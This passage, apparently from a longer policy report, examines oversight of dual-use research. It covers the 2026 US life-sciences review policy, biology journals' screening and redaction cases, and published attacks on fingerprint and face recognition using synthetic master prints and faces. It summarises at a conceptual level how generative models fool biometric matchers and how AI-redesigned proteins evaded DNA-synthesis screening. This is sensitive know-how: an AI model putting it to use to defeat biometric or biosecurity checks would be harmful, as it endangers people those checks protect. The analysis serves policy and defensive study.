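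A single government-wide body then reviews the assessment and plan. Its members are to be officials and specialists in fields including microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement, ethics and public health, who would bring knowledge of misuse that an IRE may lack. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 for urgent cases, but the funding agency makes the decision. Although the policy calls the body an "independent third-party" one, the agencies that fund research are to set it up. According to Reason, biosafety advocates prefer oversight fully outside the funding department, which would require Congress to act.

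Review continues after the grant begins. The IRE checks at least once a year that the team is following its plan. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Reviewers would then learn of an unexpected success like Fouchier's while it was still in the laboratory, if the team recognised it.

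The definitions are harder to apply than they seem from these steps. For example, a team might want to learn how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug. Resistance is one of the seven outcomes, and the team may well try to produce it in order to study it. The ban then applies if the work "could" have significant negative consequences, but a footnote tells reviewers to weigh any contribution to new medical products against those consequences, so two careful committees could easily disagree. The policy also defines the risk mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" dangerous or potentially dangerous research, although potentially dangerous projects are the ones that need such a plan to proceed.

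Huxiu quotes two critics of the policy's wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter regulation, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, says it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The policy's stated exemption for essential medical products suggests otherwise, but vague definitions could still discourage harmless work.

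### Audits, penalties and who escapes them

To check on investigators who answer no, the review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. If it audited the full 25%, an investigator who wrongly answered no on one proposal would have a one in four chance of an audit. Someone who did so on three proposals would have about a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of at least one audit. But there is no minimum, so the body could audit very few. An audit of the original answer may also miss a project that changes direction later.

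An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. New grant terms will make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. The government may also treat an investigator's violation as the institution's own.

These penalties can apply even to an honest mistake, such as failing to recognise unanticipated dangerous research. A university with hundreds of grants has far more to lose than it could gain from one doubtful project, so it will probably send borderline work to reviewers or discourage it. That would catch more dangerous projects but also add harmless ones to the review queue.

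This enforcement depends on federal money. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must report its privately funded risky projects each year. One that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures and warned that not doing so may affect its eligibility later. According to the policy, stopping dangerous research at all US organisations would take new legislation. A review of impersonation-capable research that relied on funders would have the same limit. It would mainly reach universities, because a company that trains a voice model with its own money has no grant to lose.

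### What the policy leaves to journals and programmers

The policy does not require journals to act. It says they "should consider" setting up procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and that editors who receive a manuscript on such research "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary peer review. Authors must describe their precautions and the status of the IRE's review only if a journal asks for them in cover letters.

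Any binding control over publication comes earlier, through the risk mitigation plan. A funder can make "information-related" precautions a condition of the grant, and researchers who ignore them risk the penalties. A team could therefore have an agreed way of handling a dangerous result before it had one, whereas the H5N1 reviewers had to improvise once the manuscripts were finished. However, the people who write the plan know least about the result when they first draft it, although the yearly checks let them revise it. A paper from a privately funded laboratory, or from a foreign one without US support, could still reach a journal without a plan, leaving only the editors able to stop it.

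The policy restricts purely computational research less than laboratory work. It applies to proposals that include plans to create or modify a risky agent in the laboratory, even if software produced the design. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and designing new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person that the government treats as a security risk. OSTP is to convene officials from several agencies to follow developments involving both biology and artificial intelligence. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) presents this as the administration's alternative to banning funds for biological research that uses AI.

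Exempting computational work makes practical sense in biology because a virus that exists only as a computer file cannot infect anyone, so a reviewer may have another chance to intervene before a laboratory makes it. The protection is incomplete, since someone outside the federal system could use a published design. A model that clones voices has no laboratory stage at which a reviewer could intervene. If machine learning reviewers adopted the biologists' rule with its exemption for computational work, they would exempt the models they wanted to examine.

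### What had taken effect by December 2026

The policy sets two deadlines by which federal agencies must give institutions guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in its section on implementation. The NIH uses the shorter period in its notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The main dates, counted from 20 July, are as follows.

| Days allowed | Date | What is due |
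|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 October 2026 | The single review body |
| 120 | 17 November 2026 | Agency guidance, under the implementation section and the NIH notice |
| 180 | 16 January 2027 | Agency guidance, under the opening section; IREs at institutions; new grant terms |

The best public evidence on progress is Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers. On 24 November, a week after the shorter deadline, the policy was still listed under future changes, with advice that institutions keep watching for guidance. The list included other NIH notices from as late as 16 November, so its editors were still updating it. It did not mention a working review body.

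A university's list could miss an announcement, and the delay may be shorter than it looks. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the White House released the policy only on 28 July, and 120 days from then would be 25 November. Still, Harvard's researchers could hardly have been using a new NIH process when their university had found no instructions for it.

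The funding restrictions began well before the review. In July the NIH announced that projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until its own requirements were ready. Those projects can go through the new process only when both the agency guidance and the review body exist. By early December 2026, researchers whose projects were suspended in June 2025 had therefore probably waited almost eighteen months with no way to get a decision. Judging the policy by the work it had stopped would mostly measure the effect of the 2025 suspension.

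In August 2026 the NIH proposed extending biosafety committees' work beyond engineered genetic material (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The new scope would include toxins and naturally occurring agents that cause human disease (NIH comparison table, 2026). Institutions would have to give the NIH a written assurance of compliance every four years. The public could comment until 19 October, and the proposal was still a draft in late November.

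### How well the older committees worked

The government has published few results from the older system. NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the 15 listed agents. Many projects last several years, so adding the yearly figures would count some more than once.

Only some of these projects also met the other tests for DURC. Agencies tell a White House adviser how many projects pass each test, but GAO found that HHS agencies do not share these totals with the public. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how many NIH projects involved the listed agents, but not how many the committees identified as dangerous.

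The special HHS review was much smaller. By January 2023 the department had reviewed three proposals in about five years, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. By July 2025 the total was four, all from the NIH. GAO reports that three were acceptable for funding only after changes or the removal of some work, and that the fourth received no money. GAO draws on the department's published summaries of the four cases, so its account is more reliable than Reason's claim that the panel let almost everything through without modification. The summaries show that in two cases the reviewers recommended changes but found no feasible, less risky way to answer the same scientific question.

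Such a small total could mean that dangerous proposals are rare, that the system missed them, or that researchers removed the risky parts beforehand. When a committee at the NIH's infectious disease institute decides that a proposal needs the department's review, the researchers can go ahead with that review, take out the work that triggered it, or submit something new. If they take out the work, their proposal is not counted among the four, even though review may have affected it most.

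Two evaluations in 2023 suggested that the system was also missing cases. In January, the NSABB (2023) presented draft findings from its review of the 2017 framework. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reported that the board feared an emphasis on pathogens both highly transmissible and highly virulent "could result in overlooking some research". A virus that kills a small share of the people it infects can still kill millions if it spreads widely enough. The board therefore wanted the definition to include pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or virulent. It had itself proposed the narrow approach in 2016.

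GAO's report *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) concentrated on how officials chose cases for referral and found gaps in HHS's oversight. The central problem was that the 2017 framework "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" of what an agency should "reasonably anticipate", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. HHS could not be sure that it saw every proposal it needed to see. GAO asked for a clear standard and for more public information about who the reviewers were and how they applied their criteria. By December 2025 HHS had provided neither. The 2026 policy's new standard, "non-trivial likelihood", is hardly more precise.

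The 2026 audit was more favourable. GAO found that the risk procedures of four HHS agencies were consistent with standard biosafety guidance, but it did not examine whether staff followed them or assess the reviewers' expertise, independence or power to enforce decisions. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said that their agency had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks, but the agency had also funded no DURC. GAO recommended that HHS publish the results of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised more openness once the new policy was in place.

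Researchers have also asked biosafety professionals and others who work with the DURC rules for their views. Their answers can show where instructions are confusing or the workload is heavy, which could help institutions improve their procedures. These answers are much weaker evidence about misuse, because committee members seldom learn whether anyone would have misused a result they held back.

None of these evaluations measured an effect on misuse. GAO's literature search found only hypothetical examples of theft or deliberate release from gain-of-function research, so it had no actual cases to compare before and after review began. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed knew of no incident or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research. The eighth was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, but that would have been an accident, which a committee checking proposals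 for signs of misuse might not have prevented. GAO has previously reported that it is hard to establish where a pandemic began.

The new audits could at least show how often investigators misjudge their own work. Suppose the review body checked 500 of 2,000 negative attestations at random and found five wrong. It could then estimate that about 20 of the 2,000 were wrong, including about 15 that it had not checked. The four projects that reached HHS cannot support such an estimate, because they were only the cases that someone had already noticed. The policy requires the body to publish an annual report on its recommendations, but not to publish the audit results.

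## How biology journals screen manuscripts for misuse

A risky paper can reach a journal without any committee having reviewed it, and the journal's editors may then be the last people able to stop it. Journals began to accept this responsibility formally in 2003, little more than a year after someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the press. On 9 January, publishers, scientists, security experts and officials met at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, and a smaller group stayed a second day to work out principles for journals. The 32 people who signed the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) included government officials and university scientists as well as journal editors, although Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* described the group as 32 journal editors.

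The signatories agreed that some information "presents enough risk of use by terrorists that it should not be published", although they could not yet define it. They said that if an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its potential benefit to society, the authors should change it or the journal should not publish it. But they also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. These commitments conflict in the hardest cases, because the same details may also help someone misuse the work. The signatories left each journal to design its own procedure. Within weeks, Times Higher Education (2003) pointed out that no such procedure could stop authors from posting their papers online themselves.

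### Screening at the American Society for Microbiology

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which had pressed for the 2003 meeting, has one of the best-documented procedures at its journals. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how it worked at 16 journals in February 2023. Software searches every manuscript for worrying terms, including the names of pathogens and toxins on a federal control list. People also assess the manuscript against a set of questions. Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, lists questions of this kind, such as whether the work would make a pathogen more transmissible or help it escape diagnostic tests. Its questions closely follow the Fink committee's seven categories. A referee who sees a problem ticks a box on the ASM review form, which alerts the editor.

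A flagged manuscript goes to the editor-in-chief, who may pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB, the federal biosecurity board. The keyword search takes little effort and doesn't depend on a referee's alertness, but it could miss a dangerous experiment on an unlisted virus. Referees answering the questions can catch that experiment if they recognise the danger.

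Very few manuscripts reach the committee. The sociologist Brian Rappert reports in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that three manuscripts in a sample of 16,000 ASM submissions received extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of its 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 over biosecurity concerns and rejected none on those grounds. Gordon and colleagues report that, as of February 2023, the ASM journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though they had published some with an accompanying editorial.

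### Refusals at other journals

A 2011 survey of 127 editors-in-chief found none who had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. Harris (2016), a security researcher at the University of Maryland, notes that only 11 of them had experience of biosecurity review, so the survey is weak evidence about what screening achieves. Nearly three quarters thought that editors should consider the risk. *One Study, Two Paths* describes another survey, in which about 12 of the 155 life-science journals that replied (7.7%) had a written policy. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without ever having heard the term "dual use".

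Journals do sometimes reject papers, however. Nightingale (2015), in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, recalls an editor telling an international meeting in 2008 that her journal had rejected two papers, one describing a way to hide smallpox virus from the usual tests and the other modelling anthrax attacks. The author of the smallpox paper would not change it enough to satisfy the editor and later published it elsewhere, so the rejection probably only delayed publication. Harris knew of no other rejections in more than ten years.

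*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) finds that editors almost always chose to publish papers in full, but usually asked authors to say more about their safety and security precautions. These additions may reassure readers, but they don't withhold any information from someone who wants to misuse the research.

Editors have also resisted outside pressure. The National Academies describe two cases from 2005. *Science* published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus without the text changes the NSABB had recommended. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed a paper modeling an attack on the milk supply after a federal health official objected, then published it as originally accepted.

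### The botulinum sequence withheld in 2013

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers about a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence. Scientists at the California Department of Public Health had found the toxin-producing bacterium in an infant who survived botulism. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins that each work against a particular type of toxin. Seven types were known, and in tests on mice the existing antitoxins did not neutralise this one, so the team announced an eighth, type H. *Scientific American* reported that the team would withhold the sequence until someone had developed an antidote.

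The researchers had raised the danger themselves and consulted federal agencies, and the journal waived its rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database. In the editorial *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) praised the decision and said they knew of no earlier redaction in the life sciences for security reasons. All six of them had been on the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute. This redaction was easier to carry out than the one they had recommended then, because the researchers wanted it and it would end once there was an antidote. But Casadevall and colleagues also asked who would count as a responsible scientist, how such people would get the sequence, and whether the secrecy would have a time limit.

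The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, asked for the bacterium in 2011 but did not receive it until January 2014, according to WGBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). An Army researcher told the broadcaster that he wished his laboratory had received the information two years earlier. Much of this delay came before the papers appeared and concerned access to the bacterium itself, so the journal's redaction did not cause it. But while the discoverers kept both the bacterium and the sequence to themselves, nobody else could confirm that the toxin was new or especially dangerous, KRCU Public Radio (2014) reported.

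CDC scientists eventually examined the toxin and found that it was a natural hybrid of two known types. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the original papers. CIDRAP reports that no published study had yet shown that existing antitoxins worked, but that the FDA team knew of the CDC's findings. The initial alarm had some basis. According to the 2018 review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, existing antitoxins neutralise the toxin, but 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise the standard types.

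The threat was therefore smaller than the people who kept the secret had feared, and the secrecy probably lasted longer because outsiders could not test the claim that justified it. A machine learning team that withheld a voice model because it judged the model too convincing could create the same problem, unless it let someone independent test the model.

### The horsepox paper of 2018

The next dispute was over a method for making horsepox virus, an extinct relative of smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA, and this time the researchers wanted to publish it. In 2016, the Canadian researchers told a World Health Organization committee that they had made the virus. Berger (2024) reports that the work took six months and cost only $100,000. Any journal that later received the paper could still withhold the method, but specialists already knew that making the virus was possible and cheap.

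Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it on 19 January 2018, according to ScienceAlert. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so these rejections may have had nothing to do with security. *PLOS ONE*'s publisher did consider security. A spokesperson quoted by NEWS.am said the journal's committee on dual-use research had unanimously favoured publication, partly because the work might improve vaccines.

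Critics questioned the committee's judgement of both the benefits and the risks. The virologist Stephan Becker pointed out that safe smallpox vaccines already existed and saw no market for another based on horsepox. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) argued that the techniques applied directly to recreating smallpox virus. David Evans, who led the work, replied in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* that everything in the paper was already well known in the field. Yet Noyce and Evans, the two authors who had done the experiments, accepted that the work was dual use research of concern. As with the H5N1 papers, the disagreement was largely about how much a clear account of familiar techniques helps someone who could not have assembled it alone. The committee's unanimity does not settle that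 question, and a journal's advisers may not be well placed to judge the demand for a vaccine.

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the case shows the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take a risky step without the others' agreement, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it, even if nearly everyone else thinks it unwise. Journals are in this position when authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Suppose each journal independently has an 80% chance of refusing a certain dangerous paper. Authors who try three journals have about a 49% chance of an acceptance (1 − 0.8³), and those who try ten have about an 89% chance. Stricter screening at one journal hardly changes this. Harris discusses a uniform policy under which all life-science journals would refuse work that had bypassed a required risk assessment. But if the shared rule were wrong, researchers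 with a valuable paper would have nowhere else to submit it.

### Managed access for the DNA-screening data

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) dealt with a problem much closer to forged fingerprints. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence resembles that of a dangerous protein. The paper showed that openly available AI tools could redesign such proteins so that the software did not reliably recognise them. As with forged fingerprints, a generative model finds inputs that a comparison program misclassifies, although here the aim is to avoid a match rather than produce one. The study did not establish that every redesigned protein would still be harmful.

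Microsoft researchers had noticed the weakness in 2023. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that the researchers followed the practice of computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn those who can fix it before telling the public. They contacted biosecurity experts in federal agencies and an industry consortium of DNA makers, and they helped write patches for the software before the paper came out. *The Paraphrase Project* adds that four DNA synthesis companies took part in the tests and repairs. The patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their original function.

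The team published its findings but placed the sensitive data under managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds the data and vets the people who ask for them. The H5N1 and botulinum redactions both lacked an independent keeper who could give other scientists the material they needed to check the work. Microsoft calls the result "a modified approach to peer review". Still, the authors had made most of the important choices before *Science* published anything. Microsoft lists a preprint from the team on the process, results and recommendations, dated December 2024, ten months before the journal article.

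The improved detection rates are good evidence that the delay helped defenders, but they don't show whether anyone would have misused the withheld data. The approach also works only if defenders can install a fix, which people who answer a call from a cloned voice can't do.

Managed access can also create a legal problem. Harris explains that US export rules exempt the results of fundamental research on the listed pathogens only if scientists publish and share them broadly. Authors who withhold details may therefore need a licence to send them to a foreign colleague. She sees an advantage in the licence requirement because it would give officials an orderly way to decide who should receive the details.

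### Why editors refuse so few papers

The low number of refusals could mean that screening does little, that dangerous papers are rare, or that authors withhold risky material before they submit. There is some evidence for each explanation.

Part of the explanation must be that most biology papers have nothing to do with making a pathogen worse. The US government asked the NSABB to review only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. But it is harder to believe that rarity is the whole explanation because, as Rappert points out, the United States increased its biodefence research budget by billions of dollars after 2001. Much of that money went to civilian scientists for the sort of work most likely to cause concern.

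Screeners may also overlook problems or be reluctant to act on them. British researchers who held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008 found that very few had thought about how others might misuse their work, and referees come from the same population. Harris adds that authors, institutional committees, editors and funders all have an interest in publication. According to Rappert, reviewers generally assume research will bring benefits but expect evidence of the risks. They also judge one paper at a time, and almost every paper adds only a little to what is already in print. Even a careful reviewer with these habits will nearly always recommend publication.

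Under its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Springer may send a paper for special peer review or refuse to publish it, but it expects risks to outweigh benefits "only very rarely" in papers that are otherwise good enough to publish.

The best evidence that authors hold back comes from a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Nearly one in six respondents had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism, for example by not doing a project or by communicating it differently. Only 16% of those asked completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply. But even if nobody else had changed anything, the respondents who had would make up between 2% and 3% of everyone asked. That share of people, counted over their careers, is not directly comparable with the one in 5,300 manuscripts that received extra review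 at the ASM, but it suggests that scientists make many more of these decisions privately than editors make formally.

Private restraint may be unwise. Ronald Atlas, who chaired the survey committee, warned in Inside Defense's *Dual Awareness* that some scientists might be overreacting, for example by excluding foreigners from their laboratories. Nobody reviews such decisions, and a project that a scientist quietly abandons leaves no record for others to learn from.

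The evidence suggests that journal screening rarely stops a paper and that authors withhold more than journals do, but it cannot show how many dangerous papers get through. Independent specialists could estimate that number by rereading a random sample of published papers that no journal had flagged, just as the new federal body may audit investigators who declare their projects harmless.

### Preprints and the loss of the last check

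Microbiologists recognized early that preprints, manuscripts put online before peer review, would weaken screening. Schloss (2017), in *Preprinting Microbiology*, asked preprint servers to adopt safeguards like those of traditional journals. The problem grew when scientists rushed to share results during the COVID-19 pandemic. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, warn that nobody can redact dangerous information once it is on a public server. A journal could still demand changes to the final article, but readers would already have the preprint.

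Musunuri and colleagues admit that nobody knows how reliably peer review catches such dangers. They suggest that, because a few servers host most life-science preprints, the organisations running them could ask authors to declare any earlier risk review and could screen the manuscripts that seem to need it. Journals would keep some influence, because papers in prestigious journals attract far more attention than preprints and because journals' rules shape what scientists consider acceptable. That influence is strongest on authors who care about their reputation among other scientists.

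Editors have long wanted others to check research before it reaches a journal. Nightingale recalls that editors at the 2008 meeting were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and asked for review from the start of a project. ASM made a similar request to the White House in 2023. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a September 2025 meeting where publishers, editors and a preprint publisher discussed the problem again. They still used different definitions of dual-use research, and they wanted better control of sensitive data and code as well as of papers.

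## Synthetic fingerprints and faces that match many people

Biology journals give extra scrutiny to methods that could help an attacker, but researchers who test the security of fingerprint and face recognition routinely publish such methods and win prizes for them. The paper on DeepMasterPrints, synthetic fingerprints that each match many people, won the best paper award at a biometrics conference, according to *Machine Learning Masters the Fingerprint to Fool Biometric Systems* (2018), a press release from NYU Tandon, the lead author's engineering school. Whether this openness was reckless depends on how well the forgeries work outside the laboratory and whether anyone could have fixed the weakness before publication.

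### Searching for a print that fits many people

The idea of such a print was already public. An earlier team, including three who later co-wrote DeepMasterPrints, had found real partial fingerprints that matched unusually many people and named them MasterPrints. The team had also designed synthetic ones, but only as lists of the points where ridges end or fork. An attacker needs an image to make a fake finger, and Bontrager and colleagues set out to produce one.

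The researchers trained a generator on real fingerprints to turn a list of 100 numbers into a picture of a partial print. A search program then tried many lists and used VeriFinger, a commercial fingerprint matcher, to count how many people in a database each picture matched. It used the most successful lists to choose the next ones to try. The search relied only on these counts, so the researchers did not have to know how the matcher worked. Changing the generator's inputs instead of individual pixels kept the results recognisable as fingerprints.

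As an optimisation problem, the search looks for the input z that maximises

N(z) = Σᵢ [ maxⱼ s(G(z), pᵢⱼ) > t ]

Here G(z) is the picture the generator makes from z, pᵢⱼ is the j-th stored print of person i, s is the matcher's similarity score and t is its threshold. The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so N(z) is the number of people matched. The formula takes the highest score over j because a person counts as matched if any one of their stored prints matches.

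The team had 12 partial prints from each of 720 people. It used half the people for the search and the other half to test the result. The table compares the results for the second half with those for the earlier MasterPrints on the same matcher. The figures for an ordinary print are calculated by assuming that each of the 12 comparisons independently has the stated false match rate.

| False match rate | Ordinary print (expected) | One DeepMasterPrint | One MasterPrint | Five MasterPrints in turn |
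|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 33.4% | 77.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 6.6% | 30.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

At the two looser settings, one DeepMasterPrint matched far more people than one MasterPrint and came fairly close to matching as many as five MasterPrints. At the strictest setting, it matched only four of 360 people, fewer than one MasterPrint did. It had matched 25 of a different 360 people, who were used in the search, so most of what the search found at that setting applied only to them.

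The prints also worked much less well on matchers that the search had not used. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a print modelled on phone-type sensors matched 2.8% of people on Bozorth3, a free matcher from NIST, and 3.6% on Innovatrics, a commercial one. That is two to three times the rate for an ordinary print, compared with 19 times on VeriFinger. Another print, from a generator trained on inked fingerprints, matched 23% of people on Bozorth3 but only 0.8% on Innovatrics, which is no better than chance. An attacker who doesn't know which matcher a device uses can't tell which of these results to expect.

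### From a matching image to an unlocked phone

In all of these tests, the team gave image files directly to the matcher. An attacker trying to unlock a phone would have to turn the image into an object that the sensor accepts. NYU Tandon described the prints in a subtitle as "Capable of Spoofing Smartphone Fingerprint Sensors", although the researchers had not yet tested them on a real device.

Phones are also stricter than the settings in the table. *BrutePrint* (Chen and He, 2023) gives their limit as one wrongly accepted attempt in 50,000, five times as strict as the bottom row. Phones commonly check whether a finger is alive, for example from the texture of its surface, and require a passcode after a few failures. Chen and He thought these measures had nearly eliminated the threat from fake fingers.

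Chen and He then got around the measures without a fake finger. They fed images into the connection between the sensor and the phone's processor, and exploited flaws in how phones limit failed attempts. These flaws gave them unlimited attempts on every Android phone they tried, but only ten extra attempts on iPhones, where they also could not insert images. The attacker needs the phone for several hours with its back cover off. Chen and He used ordinary fingerprint databases, but a master print would presumably make the attack faster, so a purely digital match can sometimes do harm.

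Knowing something about the victim also helps an attacker. In *PrintListener*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) inferred a fingerprint's general pattern, such as a loop or a whorl, from the faint sound of a finger swiping a screen, which a microphone can pick up during a call. They then made master prints for that pattern. At a false match rate of 0.01%, these matched, in the best cases, more than a quarter of partial prints and 9.3% of complete ones within five attempts.

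### Master faces

A group from Japan and Switzerland applied the method to faces in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020). The group combined a face generator and a face matcher that were both free to download, and produced a master face in less than a day on an ordinary PC. Other teams had already done the expensive training and published the model weights, so both models would have stayed online even if a reviewer had stopped this paper.

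*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021), from Tel Aviv University, addresses the same optimisation problem as for fingerprints, except that the database holds one photograph per person. The researchers made the search more efficient by training a small neural network, as the search ran, to predict which candidates would do well, so the program tested fewer poor ones.

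One face matched between 17% and 22% of people not used in the search, depending on which of three matchers the team tried. The team had set two of these matchers to a false match rate of about 0.1%, so an ordinary face would have matched roughly one person in a thousand. Generating faces at random and keeping the best one still matched 5% to 10% of people, which suggests that these matchers were easy to fool even without a clever search.

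The team then removed everyone the first face matched, searched again among the rest, and repeated this until it had nine faces. Together they matched 44% to 64% of the 5,749 people in the database. This is weaker evidence than the result for one face, because the team tested the nine faces on the same people it had used to find them. Shmelkin and colleagues concluded that face authentication was "extremely vulnerable".

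### Why newer matchers resisted

The same researchers soon ran the search against three newer matchers in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022). Nine faces covered only 6% to 9% of the same database. Nine ordinary faces would match about 0.9%, so the attack still worked, but much less well than before. This time the researchers called face authentication "vulnerable" rather than "extremely vulnerable".

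They also reported that nine synthetic 3D faces matched 46% of people on one 3D matcher and 51% on another. But the database contained only 116 people, and the team had set the first matcher so loosely that nine ordinary faces would have matched about 28% of those people.

Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested whether a master face made for one matcher works on another. They took the faces printed in the Tel Aviv and Japanese-Swiss papers and tried them on six recent matchers with three databases. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the average master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as an ordinary face does. The faces did no better on a database that both teams had used in their searches, so their success depended more on the matcher they were made for than on the people in the database.

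The reason is that matchers store each face as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and each matcher arranges the points differently, so a face made for a crowded region of one may land in an empty region of another. Newer training methods also push different people further apart. Terhörst and colleagues calculated that if a matcher separated everyone perfectly, even the best possible master face would match a negligible share of the people the matcher could tell apart. Their result is only a rough guide, because they solved for three to ten dimensions and extrapolated to higher ones, and because it leaves out the crowding that the attack exploits.

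Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) had found a similar pattern in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. When they tested attacks from single-matcher searches on the matcher and database used in the search, nine of 12 succeeded more often than the ordinary false match rate. When the matcher, its training data and the database were all different, only one of 48 did.

They also printed master faces on paper or showed them on a laptop, then photographed them again. By the same measure, 19 of 24 attacks succeeded. But the matchers had no check for fake faces, and they already accepted about 10% of ordinary strangers. The master faces raised this to about 20% at most. Those settings are too loose to protect a bank account, so the experiment mainly shows that a master face can still work after being printed.

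### Renting the target's own matcher

Until recently, an attacker without access to the target's matcher had little to gain from a master face. Paik and colleagues found in 2026 that access can be bought cheaply. Many services rent face matching from a company such as Amazon or Tencent, and an attacker can often find out which one and become a customer too. The researchers spent about $100 comparing photographs they had chosen, which was enough to work out how Amazon's matcher arranges faces relative to one another. They then made faces for the regions where many people's faces lie close together.

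With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and five attempts, the synthetic faces got past Amazon's matcher for about one person in 650, compared with about one in 1,900 for ordinary faces. Even the higher rate is low, so an attacker who wants a particular person's account would almost always fail.

An attacker's odds are better at a door where a camera compares each visitor with everyone on a list. By Paik and colleagues' formula, if the list has 1,000 people and the threshold is the same, five master faces have about a 76% chance of matching someone. Five ordinary faces would have about a 39% chance, so such a door would need a stricter threshold even without master faces. These tests were also digital, and the team did not attack any live system.

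The faces would also have been hard for a reviewer to judge by eye. They looked like white men but matched women and people of other ethnicities, because a matcher can score two faces as similar even when they don't look alike to a person.

### The defensive case for publishing

Bontrager and colleagues describe biometric security as an arms race in which researchers have to look for weaknesses so that others can fix them. They argue that designers sometimes need a working attack, not just proof of a weakness, to judge how urgent the danger is. Bontrager told NYU Tandon that the results should be "a wake-up call for device manufacturers" and that they showed the need for more than one kind of check at login.

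The later history of master faces supports part of this argument. Terhörst and colleagues could test the alarming claims of 2021 because the original papers had printed the faces under a licence that allowed reuse. Outside scientists could not test the claims about the new botulinum toxin until its discoverers shared the bacterium. But openness also helped the attack. Paik and colleagues learned which problems they had to solve from published explanations of why master faces failed on new matchers.

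Some details help attackers more clearly than they help anyone else. Shmelkin and colleagues suggested that deepfake tools might animate a master face so that it passed a check for a living person. The warning may help designers, but the experiment was left for future work, so they had nothing to test.

Generators also have a use unrelated to attacks. Synthetic fingerprints belong to nobody, so researchers could share large collections of them to train or test matchers without exposing real prints, which people cannot replace after a leak. The privacy benefit would be incomplete if the generator reproduced prints from its training data.

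Bontrager and colleagues accept that their generator captured only part of the variety in real prints, and they took the high false match rate of its output as a sign that common features appeared too often. A matcher trained on that output might have too few examples of rare ones to learn from. A reviewer could still preserve the generator's use for training by letting the team release it without the search program or the finished master prints.

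### Warning those who can fix the flaw

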